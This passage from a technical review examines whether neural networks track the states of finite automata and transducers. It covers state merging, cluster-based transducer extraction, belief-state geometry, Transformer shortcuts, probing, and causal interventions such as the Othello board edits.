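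Nothing in the training objective rewards merging, so why does it happen? Suppose two strings should give the same output and the network is right about only one of them. Nearby vectors give similar outputs, so moving the second vector towards the first reduces the error. Van Rossem and Saxe turned this into a model of two vectors that training can move freely. If d is the final distance between them, then

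d² = ½A + √(¼A² + B²).

B measures how much the correct outputs differ across all continuations in the training data. A is the initial squared distance minus a term that grows with the number of continuations and with how sharply the outputs initially change between the two vectors. The vectors stay apart if B is not zero, but if B is zero and A is negative, the two terms cancel and d is zero, so the vectors merge. The model predicts that vectors merge only with enough data and small initial weights. It also predicts that the vectors for longer strings merge first, because small weights shrink the distance between two vectors at every step. The experiments matched all three predictions.

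All 103,460 pairs of vectors that merged belonged to strings with the same correct outputs after every continuation. This is not very surprising, because a network can't produce different outputs from the same vector, and this one had learned to produce the correct outputs. The number of pairs that didn't merge is more informative. There are 2,046 strings of one to ten symbols, and roughly a million pairs of them have the same parity. If the count comes from a single network and its training strings, only about a tenth of the possible mergers took place. The final automaton had many more than two states before a standard minimisation algorithm reduced it to the two-state parity machine.

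A network can generalise perfectly and still use several internal states where the minimal machine has one. These redundant states may be one reason for the frozen probe's mismatches on SIP's fine-tuned networks. Minimising an extracted machine before comparing it with the gold transducer removes this problem.

### Building a transducer from clusters

Ginn and colleagues apply clustering to transducers and to natural data. They aim to build accurate transducers rather than to explain networks, so they design the network for that purpose. An alignment algorithm first assigns a piece of the output, possibly empty, to each input symbol. A small recurrent network then learns to predict each piece from its current vector and the next input symbol, just as a transducer uses its current state and the next symbol. A penalty on the weights limits how much an update can increase the differences between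 vectors, to encourage the vectors to cluster around a few points.

After training, Ginn and colleagues run the network on the training strings and on artificial strings that supply transitions missing from the training data. They cluster the resulting vectors with k-means. For each cluster and symbol, they collect every output and next cluster that occurred.

Vectors in the same cluster often have conflicting transitions on the same symbol. Suppose that on reading a 0, 60 vectors in cluster A output nothing and move to cluster B, 40 output 0 and move to cluster C, and one does something else. With a threshold of ten, the algorithm keeps the first two transitions and discards the third. It trains a classifier to separate the two groups of vectors, and splits A into A₁ and A₂. Clusters that led to A on some symbol may now lead to both A₁ and A₂, so the algorithm rechecks those clusters and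 splits them too if necessary. Once the conflicts are gone, it removes unreachable states and minimises the transducer.

The table shows the average percentage of held-out words for which the whole output was correct. OSTIA, the classical alternative, starts from a tree of the training examples and merges states whenever no example contradicts the merge.

| Task | Languages | Clustering | OSTIA | Transducers written by hand |
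|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflecting words | 22 | 76 | 16 | 90 |
| Spelling to pronunciation | 15 | 33 | 6 | – |
| Modernising old spellings | 7 | 51 | 44 | – |

OSTIA fits its training examples perfectly and still generalises badly, so the network's vectors contain useful information about which states belong together. Pronunciation is harder because it often depends on the next letter. The c sounds different in "cat" and "cent", but a network that reads from left to right can't tell the two sounds apart until it reads the letter after the c.

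A good score doesn't mean the method has found the right machine. For Cebuano, the extracted transducer has 280 states and the handwritten one has 30, yet both get 86.5% of the test words right. The extracted transducer may be larger partly because the minimisation treats each pair of input and output as a single symbol. It doesn't first move outputs to the earliest possible transition, as Mohri's procedure does, so states that differ only in when they produce output remain separate.

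Researchers must also still choose the number of clusters. Ginn and colleagues try values from 50 up to the number of distinct vectors, along with other settings, and keep the transducer that does best on a separate set of words. This makes sense for their purpose, but it gives weaker evidence about the network, because the transducer that does the task best may not be the one that follows the network most closely, including its mistakes.

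### A belief over states

So far, the string has always determined the state, but in a hidden Markov model it often doesn't. The model moves between hidden states at random and emits a symbol at each move, so someone who sees only the symbols may be unable to tell which state it is in. The best they can do is keep a belief, which is a probability for each state.

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) uses a model that repeatedly writes 0, then 1, then a random bit. Its states, S₀, S₁ and S_R, are named after what it writes next. At the start, each has probability 1/3. If the first symbol is a 1, it came from either S₁, which always writes 1, or S_R, which writes 1 half the time. The model is therefore now in S_R with probability 2/3 and in S₀ with probability 1/3. If the next symbol is a 0, S₀ and S₁ become equally likely.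 One more symbol then identifies the state, because S₀ can only write 0 and S₁ can only write 1.

In general, let η be the belief written as a row of probabilities, and let T⁽ˣ⁾ be the matrix whose entries give the probability of writing x while moving from one state to another. After the symbol x, the new belief is

η′ = η T⁽ˣ⁾ / (η T⁽ˣ⁾ **1**),

where **1** is a column of ones, so the denominator makes the probabilities sum to 1. The old belief and the symbol fully determine the new one. Beliefs are therefore themselves the states of a deterministic machine, though it may have infinitely many. For a deterministic transducer with a known start state, the belief always gives one state a probability of 1, and there is nothing more to represent than the state itself. (The probabilities that a linear probe assigns to a transducer's states are something else. They reflect how well the probe fits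 its labels, not any uncertainty in the network.)

Shai and colleagues trained small Transformers to predict the next symbol emitted by such models. One of the models, Mess3, has three hidden states, so each belief is a point in a triangle, and the possible beliefs form a fractal. A linear map from the network's 64-dimensional vectors to beliefs reproduced the fractal, including on data not used to fit the map. When the researchers shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the fitted points collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

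A second model writes two random bits and then a third that indicates whether they differ. There are 36 distinct beliefs about its state, many of which predict the same next symbol. Distances between the network's representations of these beliefs matched the distances between the true beliefs (R² = 0.95) much better than they matched the distances between next-symbol predictions (R² = 0.31). The network thus kept distinctions that affect only later symbols. The whole pattern appeared only when Shai and colleagues joined the vectors from all layers. A probe on one layer, like the one in Lindemann and colleagues' experiment, can miss a state that is spread across several.

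Fitting these maps requires labels, and Shai and colleagues used beliefs computed from the known model. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) relied less on labels by using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the vectors vary most without being given any beliefs. They also found the Mess3 fractal this way.

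They also worked out how a one-layer Transformer gets to it. The belief formula is recursive, but attention handles all earlier symbols at once. It adds up a separate correction for each symbol, as if that symbol were the only evidence:

π + Σ_s [P(state now | symbol at position s) − π],

where π is the belief before any symbols. In Mess3, the weight of a symbol n places back shrinks as (1 − 3x)ⁿ, where x is the probability of moving to each of the other two states. With x = 0.15, a symbol three places back counts for about a sixth as much as the current one. The sum produces a different fractal from the true one, and the next part of the layer, which works on each position separately, bends it into shape. When x exceeds 1/3 the weights alternate in sign, which a single set of attention weights can't do because they are never negative. As the theory predicts, the network then needs a second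 set.

The states a network represents may not be those of an ordinary hidden Markov model. *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (2025) studied sequences that have a more compact description in the mathematics of quantum theory. The activations of both Transformers and recurrent networks fitted beliefs over this compact description better than beliefs over a classical approximation, so a probe for the classical states would have targeted the wrong representation.

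*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found patterns in six open language models, with no further training, that were similar to those in small networks trained on a single process. Each language model was given sequences of 20,000 symbols from 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of them newly designed. Linear maps recovered the beliefs with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99. Moving the activations towards another belief shifted the predictions towards those implied by that belief.

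Part of this success comes simply from recent symbols, which are easy to read from the activations and largely determine the belief. In three of the four families of models, the maps also did surprisingly well on sequences of independent symbols, which have no hidden state to follow. In most cases, the real sequences still gave a better fit once the belief depended on enough symbols. Balcells and colleagues acknowledge that they have no unsupervised evidence, and that they chose their hidden Markov models for low randomness and distinctive patterns of belief.

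### Why Transformers are harder

A recurrent network computes each transition between clusters, so one can take a vector from cluster A, feed in a symbol and see which cluster the next vector falls in. A Transformer encoder has no function that turns the vector at one position into the vector at the next. If vectors in cluster A are usually followed by vectors in cluster B after a 0, that may only be because both positions attend to the same earlier symbols. The clusters could therefore form a perfect transition table even if the network never uses it to get from one state to the next.

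Van Rossem and Saxe ran into a related problem when they counted states in a one-layer Transformer trained on modular subtraction. The vectors showed no clear pattern of merging, although the attention weights did. The count also depended heavily on the threshold for treating two vectors as the same. A much larger or smaller threshold gave either a single state or as many states as inputs. Ginn and colleagues say other attempts to extract automata from Transformers have had mixed success.

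Another difficulty with SIP's fine-tuned networks is that a vector in the encoder represents the current symbol, and probably the position, as well as the state. Four clusters from k-means could easily be four groups of symbols. It would be better to cluster the vectors for each symbol separately, so that the symbol itself can't produce the clusters. If the vectors for k fell into three clear groups, each with its own output for k, that would be evidence, independent of the probe's labels, of distinct states. One would still have to match the groups of k's to the groups of m's, for instance by checking which groups come before the same outputs when the rest of the string is identical.

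## Different algorithms that produce the same states

A probe that correctly predicted the state at every position of every string would show that a network encodes the right states, but not how it computes them. A transducer computes each state from the previous one. A Transformer can compute the same states without doing this, often in more than one way.

### A symbol as a function on states

Each symbol in a deterministic machine acts as a function from states to states, because reading it sends each state to one next state. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) build their theory on this idea in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*. They write each function as a list of the states' destinations, in order. In the leading-zeros machine, the symbol 0 is the function [0 1], which sends each state to itself. The symbols 1 and 2 are both [1 1], which sends both states to q1.

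Reading two symbols applies two functions in turn, and the result is another function on states. A whole string is therefore also a function, and the machine's state after the string is wherever that function sends the start state. Composition is associative, which means that

(f then g) then h = f then (g then h).

The final state depends on the order of the symbols but not on how they are grouped. A transducer stores only its current state, so it has to start from the left. A network that receives the whole string at once can compose the transitions for the last two symbols before it has computed the state the transducer will be in when it reaches them.

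### Eight symbols in seven steps or three rounds

Suppose a machine has states 0, 1 and 2 and starts in state 0. The symbol a moves the machine from state 0 to 1, from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 0, so its function is [1 2 0]. The symbol b swaps states 0 and 1 and leaves 2 unchanged, so its function is [1 0 2].

On the string abbaaaba, the machine passes through the states 1, 0, 1, 2, 0, 1, 0 and 1. Composing the eight functions from left to right takes seven compositions, and each one after the first needs the result of the one before.

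Alternatively, one can start with neighbouring pairs:

- Round 1: ab = [0 2 1], ba = [2 1 0], aa = [2 0 1], ba = [2 1 0].
- Round 2: abba = [2 0 1], aaba = [0 2 1].
- Round 3: abbaaaba = [1 0 2].

The last function sends state 0 to state 1, the same final state as before. There are still seven compositions, but those within a round don't depend on each other, so a parallel machine needs only three rounds.

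This tree gives only the state after the last symbol, but state tracking requires the state at every position. Liu and colleagues use a standard parallel algorithm that computes all of these states. In round r, each position composes its function with the one held 2^(r−1) places to its left. The table shows what each position holds.

| Position | Symbol | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 | True state |
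|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | [1 2 0] | [1 2 0] | [1 2 0] | 1 |
| 2 | b | [0 2 1] | [0 2 1] | [0 2 1] | 0 |
| 3 | b | [0 1 2] | [1 2 0] | [1 2 0] | 1 |
| 4 | a | [2 1 0] | [2 0 1] | [2 0 1] | 2 |
| 5 | a | [2 0 1] | [2 0 1] | [0 1 2] | 0 |
| 6 | a | [2 0 1] | [1 0 2] | [1 2 0] | 1 |
| 7 | b | [0 2 1] | [1 0 2] | [0 2 1] | 0 |
| 8 | a | [2 1 0] | [0 2 1] | [1 0 2] | 1 |

After round 3, the first entry of every list is the correct state. Before that, a position's list may cover only its most recent symbols. For example, after round 2, position 7 holds [1 0 2], the combined effect of the last four symbols. It gives the state the machine would reach from each possible starting state, but not which state the machine was in before those symbols. The algorithm never computes the state at position 7 from the state at position 6.

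A Transformer can carry out one round per layer. In round r, one attention head keeps each position's own function and another copies the function from 2^(r−1) places back. The layer's feed-forward part, which works on each position separately, then composes the two.

### Shortcuts for particular machines

Many machines don't need even this much. For leading zeros, a single attention head can look for an earlier non-zero symbol. Liu and colleagues describe such a head for a general memory unit, a machine that stores the most recent value written to it. Applied to leading zeros, the head gives position j the score

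c(j/T − z_j),

where T is the length of the string, z_j is 1 if the symbol at j is a 0 and is 0 otherwise, and c is a large constant. On the string 0200, the scores before multiplying by c are −0.75, 0.5, −0.25 and 0. From the last position, the highest score belongs to the 2. With c at about 19, the value in their proof, the softmax gives the 2 more than 99.9% of the attention, and the head reports q1. If all the symbols so far are zeros, the highest score belongs to a zero, which stands for q0. The head finds the state in one step at every position, however many zeros come in between.

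Parity needs a different shortcut. A head that attends equally to all positions computes the average of the 0s and 1s, which gives the number of 1s once the length is known. The feed-forward part then looks up whether that number is even. This also takes one layer, but the feed-forward part has to store an answer for every count that can occur.

The machine with the symbols a and b combines counting and sign changes. If one treats its states as numbers modulo 3, then a adds 1, and b reverses the sign and then adds 1. Let B_i be the number of b's among the first i symbols. The state after t symbols is

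(−1)^(B_t) × Σ (−1)^(B_i) modulo 3,

where the sum runs from i = 1 to t. For abbaaaba, the terms of the sum are +1, −1, +1, +1, +1, +1, −1 and −1, which add up to 2. The string contains three b's, so the state is −2, which is the same as 1 modulo 3. A network can do this with one layer that counts the b's and another that adds up the signs, however long the string is.

A network could find the states of this small machine in at least three ways. It could step through them, compose functions in a tree, or count b's and add signs. If it does any of these correctly, a probe on its final layer will find the same states.

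### How many layers a shortcut needs

Liu and colleagues define a shortcut as a family of networks, one for each string length T, that compute the correct states using a number of layers that grows more slowly than T. They also want layer width to grow at most polynomially with T, because a very wide network could memorise the answer for every string.

Their first theorem is that a Transformer with log₂ T layers, rounded up, can compute the states of any finite automaton on strings of length T, using the parallel composition described above. For a machine with four states, the construction needs only ten numbers per position. Doubling the string's length adds one layer. Six layers are enough for 35 symbols, and seven are enough for 110.

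Their second theorem concerns solvable machines, which decompose into modular counters and memory units. Each component may use the states of the components before it, much as the second layer above uses the number of b's. The number of layers then depends only on the number of states, not on the length of the string. This result relies on Krohn and Rhodes's 1965 theorem, which decomposes finite automata somewhat as one factorises integers. In the general construction, the width can grow doubly exponentially with the number of states, which limits the guarantee's practical use.

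Every deterministic transducer with up to four states is solvable in this sense, because the components in its decomposition never have more states than the original machine, and every group of permutations of four or fewer objects is solvable. Missing transitions don't affect this, because filling them in arbitrarily doesn't change the states on any string the machine can read. All the machines in SIP's pre-training and in the frozen-probe experiment therefore have constant-depth shortcuts as well as logarithmic-depth ones.

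A network can simulate some machines with even fewer layers. Liu and colleagues consider a walker on a row of n places with a wall at each end, where the symbols mean "left" and "right". Two layers are enough to track the walker's position for any n. The network finds the last time the walker was at a wall, then adds up the steps since.

Five is the smallest number of objects for which the permutations made with an even number of swaps form a group that is neither a counter nor a combination of counters. There are 60 of these permutations, and Liu and colleagues give 60 as the number of states in the smallest non-solvable machine, with one state for each permutation. By their own definition, however, five states are enough, if the state is the position of one chosen object.

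No Transformer of constant depth can follow a non-solvable machine on strings of every length unless two classes of problems, TC⁰ and NC¹, are the same. This theorem assumes that width grows at most polynomially with string length and that numerical precision grows logarithmically. TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve with gates that test whether enough of their inputs are on. NC¹ contains those that circuits can solve with simpler gates if the depth may grow with the logarithm of the input length. Barrington showed in 1986 that tracking permutations of five objects is as hard as any problem in NC¹, so a fixed number of layers that could do it for every length would be enough for all of NC¹. Complexity theorists generally conjecture that the two classes differ.

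The limit concerns what happens as strings get longer, so a particular network could still handle permutations of five objects at a particular length. It also doesn't help identify SIP's algorithm, because it doesn't apply to machines with four states.

Step-by-step constructions also exist for networks without recurrence. Dhayalkar (2025), in *Neural Networks as Universal Finite-State Machines*, represents the possible states of an automaton by a vector s of zeros and ones. Each symbol x has a matrix T^x of transitions, and the update is

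s_t = 1[T^(x_t) s_(t−1) > 0],

which puts a 1 wherever a transition leads from a possible state. The number of layers grows linearly with the string, though the layers reuse the same matrices. For a deterministic machine, each vector contains a single 1 that marks the current state. In Dhayalkar's network the intermediate results are states, while in the logarithmic construction they are functions on states. The final results are the same.

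### What Transformers learned, and where it failed

Training may not find a shortcut even if one exists, so Liu and colleagues trained Transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 machines, using strings of 100 symbols. Unlike in SIP, the training labels gave the correct state at every position. For every machine, the best of 20 runs got more than 99% of states right. These networks had at most 16 layers for 100 symbols, so they cannot have processed the string one transition per layer.

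It is hard to infer the algorithm from the number of layers the models needed. Two layers were enough for parity and three for the symmetries of a square, while all permutations of five objects took 13, which fits the theory. But the even permutations of four objects, a solvable case, took ten layers to reach 99%, and the even permutations of five objects took only seven. Liu and colleagues suggest that larger groups may be easier to learn because their state labels carry more information. Training was also unstable. With eight layers, the best run on parity got 99.7% of states right and the median run 84.9%.

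SIP trains the network on outputs instead of states, which is closer to another experiment by Liu and colleagues. In that experiment, the network was trained to predict only part of the state, such as whether a walker was at a wall. The best runs still scored 99.6% or more on all the machines tested. When Liu and colleagues instead hid the labels at random positions, Transformers got much worse at permutations of five objects as the labels became rarer, while an LSTM, a recurrent network with memory cells, did not.

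The Transformers' learned solutions were brittle outside the training distribution. Liu and colleagues trained a Transformer and an LSTM on parity, using strings of 40 symbols in which 0 and 1 were equally likely, then tested them on strings of the same length with different proportions of 1s. The Transformer's accuracy fell sharply as the proportion moved away from one half, while the LSTM stayed perfect. One would expect this drop from a network that counts the 1s and then looks up whether the total is even, because totals far from 20 were rare in training.

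Low counts caused more errors than high ones, although both kinds of count were rare at the end of a training string. Low counts do occur in training, but mostly near the beginning of a string, so the network may have learned to associate a count with a position. Shifting the position numbers at random during training improved the results for low counts considerably.

Transformers trained on strings of 40 symbols also quickly lost accuracy on longer strings, up to 128 symbols, on both parity and nested brackets. Shifting the positions helped but did not solve the problem. The Transformer became effectively recurrent, and generalised as well as the LSTM, when it wrote down each state and read it back before going on to the next symbol, and had a bias towards recent positions. The bias was necessary because a network can ignore the states it has written and continue to use the shortcut.

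Poor length generalisation doesn't by itself show that a model uses a shortcut. SIP's accuracy falls on strings of 90 or more symbols, but this could come from unfamiliar positions alone, as Lindemann and colleagues suspect, even if the model computes step by step. A logarithmic shortcut is also exactly correct on long strings if it has enough layers and its attention heads can find the right positions.

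### Why recurrent networks have less freedom

A recurrent network that gets every string right has far fewer options. Casey (1996), in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation, with Application to Recurrent Neural Networks*, proved that such a network must organise its vectors to mimic the states of the minimal automaton. According to a textbook chapter, *DTRNN based on sigmoid units*, each state q must have its own, non-overlapping region of vectors. From any point in the region for q, reading a symbol σ must lead to a point in the region for the next state, δ(q, σ).

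The vector is all the network retains of the earlier symbols, so if one vector belonged to the regions of two states, the network would give the wrong answer on some continuation. This is why the merged states in Michalenko and colleagues' networks were puzzling.

This last condition is essential. Ginn and colleagues chose simple recurrent networks partly because the next vector depends only on the current vector and the symbol. An LSTM also carries information forward in its memory cells, so its hidden vector alone need not separate the states. The argument therefore has to cover everything the network carries from one step to the next.

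The theorem also assumes that the computation is robust, meaning that small errors in the vector don't change the answer. Each region must therefore have an interior, so that there is some room for error around a point. The errors must also be limited in size. Gaussian noise can occasionally move a vector from one region to another, however far apart they are, and Maass and Sontag showed in *Analog neural nets with Gaussian or other common noise distributions* that recurrent networks with such noise cannot recognise many regular languages. If noise switched "even" and "odd" in 1% of a parity network's steps, the network would be right only about 57% of the time after 100 symbols.

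In *Correction to Proof That Recurrent Neural Networks Can Robustly Recognize Only Regular Languages*, Casey later corrected the proof of a corollary that recurrent networks with noise can perform only finite-state computations. This corollary differs from the claim about how the networks represent the states.

Even when all its conditions are met, the theorem does not guarantee one tight cluster per state. A region can contain several clusters, which is consistent with the redundant states that van Rossem and Saxe found in their parity network. A linear probe may also be unable to separate the regions. The theorem does not cover a network that only does well on test data. The email network that accepted 25.net, for example, did not compute the intended language, so it did not have to mirror that language's automaton.

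Recurrence also doesn't guarantee that a network can track states. *Metric Automata Theory* (2025) shows that Mamba, a recurrent alternative to the Transformer, cannot in general recognise star-free languages exactly at finite precision. These are regular languages whose automata do no counting in cycles, such as the set of strings that contain a non-zero symbol. Mamba can approximate these languages, with some generalisation to longer strings, because its vectors can form suitably separated regions. No such regions exist for parity, which explains why Mamba fails on it in practice.

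If a recurrent network meets Casey's conditions and answers correctly on all strings, then its vectors contain the states, and the states update correctly. The network's later outputs also depend on these vectors, because it keeps nothing else from the prefix. None of this follows from a Transformer's correct answers, because later positions can attend to all the earlier ones. A Transformer keeps a vector for every symbol in the prefix, and the symbols are enough to tell different states apart. This set of vectors grows with each symbol, so the network never has to return to an earlier configuration the way a finite state machine returns to an earlier state.

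The result of Lindemann and colleagues is more informative because we could not have inferred from good outputs alone that a probe would find the states in SIP's encoder.

### Predictions for each layer

The algorithms produce the same final states, but each state becomes available at a different layer depending on the algorithm. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* calculates the share of states that a probe should find after layer l for a string of T symbols. If a network handles one symbol per layer, the share is l/T, because the network has the states for the first l positions. If it composes functions in a tree, the share is 2^l/T. A constant-depth algorithm has all the states after some fixed layer. The table gives the shares for 32 symbols, with a constant-depth algorithm that takes two layers, like the one for the a and b machine.

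| Layer | One symbol per layer | Tree | Constant depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 6% | 0% |
| 2 | 6% | 13% | 100% |
| 3 | 9% | 25% | 100% |
| 4 | 13% | 50% | 100% |
| 5 | 16% | 100% | 100% |
| 12 | 38% | 100% | 100% |

A probe would score somewhat higher than this, because it would guess some of the remaining states correctly. One should therefore measure accuracy at each position as well as on average. With a tree, the number of positions where the state is readable should double with each layer, starting from the left. The paper also considers a mixed algorithm for permutations, which uses a fixed number of layers to find whether the number of swaps so far is even, then a tree to find the rest of the state. With this algorithm, a probe for evenness should succeed several layers before a probe for the full state.

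These differences would be harder to detect with random machines because, by the earlier estimate, about half of the wrong paths disappear at each symbol. A function that covers the last four symbols would leave an average of 0.19 wrong paths, and one that covers the last eight would leave about 0.01. A tree would therefore determine nearly every state after three rounds, whatever the length of the string. Its results would resemble those of a constant-depth algorithm, or of a network that examines only the last eight symbols. Machines whose symbols permute the states, such as parity or the a and b machine, avoid this problem.

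A network's errors are also evidence of which algorithm it uses. A network with L layers should fail after about L symbols if it processes one symbol per layer, and after about 2^L if it combines them in a tree. A network that counts should instead make errors on unusual counts, even when the length stays the same. Length and count are easy to vary separately in the test strings.

A network's behavior after an error can also help show which algorithm it uses. If a network that steps through the string mistakes state 1 for state 0 in the a and b machine, it should update the wrong state correctly and stay wrong, because neither symbol can merge two states. A network that counts separately for each position could be wrong at one position and right at the next, a transition the machine could not make. In a tree, some positions share intermediate results, so an error in a shared function should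 affect a particular group of positions. One could check these predictions against the frozen probe's existing mistakes, but only if those mistakes reflect errors in the network rather than in the probe. The random four-state machines are again not ideal, because the correct and incorrect paths often merge soon after an error.

The most direct evidence for a tree would be finding its intermediate functions in the network. In the a and b machine, after the second round, position 7 should contain [1 0 2], the effect of the last four symbols from each of the three possible states. One could train a probe to predict each entry. A network that only carries the current state forward does not need to represent where the machine would have gone from the other two states. But recent symbols are often easy to read, and a probe might compute a short function from them, so one would need a comparison.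 If the network uses a tree, then after the second round the functions for windows of four symbols should be easier to read than those for windows of three, which the tree computes only near the start of a string.

Since a network may not use what a probe can read, *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* combines probes with interventions.

### Which algorithms are open to SIP

SIP's encoder has the 12 layers of ByT5-small. If it handled one transition per layer, it could not get beyond the twelfth symbol, yet it does well on strings of up to 35 symbols. Stepping through 35 symbols would require about three transitions per layer. This makes it unlikely that the encoder steps through the whole string one transition at a time, though a network could still step through a short window of recent symbols.

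A tree over 35 symbols needs only six rounds, which leaves six layers for other work, including finding the function for each symbol. The transitions in the description list where each state goes when a given symbol is read, so the symbol's vector could collect these pairs of states through attention before any composition begins. After fine-tuning there is no description, so the functions would have to come from the tunable prefix or the changed weights.

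Lindemann and colleagues mention Liu and colleagues' logarithmic construction as one potential mechanism. The proof covers Transformers in which each position attends only to the left, but an encoder can do the same if its heads learn to ignore positions to the right. Lindemann and colleagues did not test whether their model uses this construction. They probed only the top layer, and a tree, a count and a search through recent symbols would all have finished by then, so the probe's accuracy is consistent with any of the three.

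Probing the other layers would take fairly little work. One could train separate probes at each layer of the pre-trained network for the state and for functions over windows of two, four and eight symbols. The existing network could take descriptions of permutation machines with three or four states as input, though such machines were rare in SIP's pre-training and it might need more training on them. One could then freeze all the probes and apply them after fine-tuning, as Lindemann and colleagues did with theirs. If the probes could still read the window functions at the same layers, that would be much better evidence than the final states alone that fine-tuning reuses a process for finding states.

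## Changing the decoded state to see whether the output follows

Probing every layer would show where a network's states can be decoded, but not whether its output depends on them. Testing that requires replacing the representation of one state with that of another and checking whether the network then outputs what the transducer would output from the new state.

Neither the SIP paper nor the chapter on SIP in Lindemann's thesis reports an experiment that changes the decoded state to see whether the output follows. Lindemann still concludes in the thesis's abstract that SIP makes the network simulate transitions between states in its hidden representations. Experiments on other networks show how one could test this conclusion, and how a successful result can mislead.

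### Giving one string the state of another

On the input 0001, the leading-zeros machine is in q0 before every symbol, and its output is 1. If we force it into q1 before the second symbol, it copies the remaining symbols, and its output is 001.

To make the same change in a network, we need a second string, the source, that puts the machine in q1 at that point, such as 2001. We run the network on 2001 and save its vector at position 2. Then we run it on 0001, the base, replace the vector at position 2 with the saved one, and let the network finish. This is an interchange intervention, which sets part of a system to the value it has on a different input. The new vector is at least one that the network produces on a real string.

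Both strings have a 0 at position 2, so the swap does not change the current symbol. But it also transfers everything else in the vector, which may include a record that the first symbol was a 2. Changing only the state requires replacing only the part of the vector that represents it, such as the directions a probe uses.

The result also depends on which layer we change. In a transducer, changing one state changes the states after it. In a Transformer's encoder, a swap in the top layer comes too late to affect the vectors at other positions, so the decoder would receive q1 at position 2 and q0 at positions 3 and 4. If the decoder reads the state separately at each position, it will copy the second 0, drop the third and write 01. If it writes 001 instead, it must be carrying the new state forward itself. A swap in a lower layer could also produce 001 if the encoder computes the later states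 from the one we changed.

### Causal abstraction

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, define what it takes for a network to implement an algorithm. They describe both as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables with a function for each variable that computes its value from the values of others. For the leading-zeros machine on strings of four symbols, the variables are the symbols X₁ to X₄, the states Q₁ to Q₄ before each symbol, and the pieces of output Y₁ to Y₄. The functions are

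Q₁ = q0, Qₜ₊₁ = δ(Qₜ, Xₜ), Yₜ = λ(Qₜ, Xₜ),

where δ gives the next state and λ gives what the machine writes. An intervention replaces one or more of these functions with a constant, such as Q₂ = q1. Let Run(H) be the values of all the variables in a model H, and Run(Hᵢ) their values after the intervention i.

The network is a second causal model, L, whose variables are its activations. Comparing it with the machine requires an alignment. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) defines an alignment as a division of the low-level variables into groups together with a map for each group. Every variable Z of the machine gets its own group of activations, and a map π_Z turns the values of that group into a value of Z. One more group holds the activations that correspond to nothing in the machine. Together, the maps give a translation τ from activations to the machine's variables,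 and a translation ω from interventions on whole groups to interventions on the machine. The machine is a constructive abstraction of the network if

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every intervention i that ω translates. In words, intervening on the network and then translating the result must give the same values as translating the intervention and then running the machine.

In the example, ω(i) sets Q₂ to q1, so the right-hand side includes Q₃ = q1, Q₄ = q1 and the output 001. A network that writes 01 does not match this causal model, but it might match another in which each Qₜ depends directly on X₁ to Xₜ₋₁ and not on Qₜ₋₁. The two models have the same states and outputs on every string, so no probe on the final states could distinguish them, but their outputs differ after an intervention. Causal abstraction can therefore address the algorithm claim as well as the dependence claim, if one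 intervenes in the right places.

Trained networks tend to spread a variable over many units that also serve other purposes, so swapping groups of single units is often too crude. Geiger and colleagues allow the experimenter to first apply a one-to-one map to the activations, such as a rotation, then swap some of the new coordinates and map back. Distributed alignment search trains the rotation so that the network's outputs after swaps match the algorithm's. The usual score is interchange-intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts.

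Geiger and colleagues describe a network that judges whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, where the objects in each pair are either alike or different. The obvious algorithm has one variable for each pair. Researchers could not find these variables in any grouping of single units, but they did find them after rotating the network's activations.

### Editing the board in an Othello network

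In the board game Othello, the board and a move together determine the next board, much as a state and a symbol determine the next state. Players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each new disc flips the opposing discs that it encloses. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer Transformer to predict legal moves from 20 million random games. The network received only lists of moves, without the board or the rules. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. When the training games left out one of the four possible opening moves but the test games included it, the error rate was still only 0.02%, so the network had not simply memorised games.

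Linear probes that labelled each square as black, white or empty were wrong at least 20% of the time, not much better than the error rate of about 27% on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer were wrong as little as 1.7% of the time, compared with about 26% on an untrained network.

To test whether the network used this board, Li, Hopkins and colleagues changed one square at a time. They adjusted the vector x for the latest move by gradient descent until the probe read the altered board B′:

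x′ = x − α ∂Loss(probe(x), B′)/∂x,

where α sets the size of each step. They had to repeat the edit in every layer from a chosen one upwards, because the later layers would otherwise bring back information about the old board from vectors they had not edited.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the linear probes had failed because of their labels. The network records each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), rather than as black or white. With these labels, linear probes were right on up to 99.6% of squares, compared with about 75% for the colours. A disc's colour depends on whose it is and on whether the move number is odd or even. These two facts combine like the two binary units that were equal for q0 and unequal for q1, a combination that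 no linear probe can read. A network that imitated a transducer could similarly number its states differently at odd and even positions. A single state relabelling for the whole string would then fail, even if the network had tracked the states perfectly.

The linear code also made editing easier. Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction to the network's vector in each layer. In 1,000 test cases, they compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting each illegal move predicted and each legal move missed as an error. The table gives the average number of errors.

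| Change to the board | No edit | Gradient descent with a non-linear probe | Adding a linear direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipping a disc | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Erasing a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

The network's moves almost always fitted the board that the researchers had written into its activations. According to Nanda and colleagues, the original edits worked even for boards that no legal game could reach, so familiar sequences of moves can't easily explain the result. This is good evidence for the dependence claim. The tests provide little evidence about updating, because they check only the next move, not whether later boards would follow from the edited one.

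Nanda and colleagues also found that the network encodes which discs each move flips. Subtracting the "flipped" direction for one such disc reduced the average number of errors from 1.69 to 0.49. The flipped discs are the difference between one board and the next, so a network that updated its board move by move would need this information. But a game can have 60 moves and the network has only eight layers, so it can't be making one update per layer, and it is unclear why it represents the flips.

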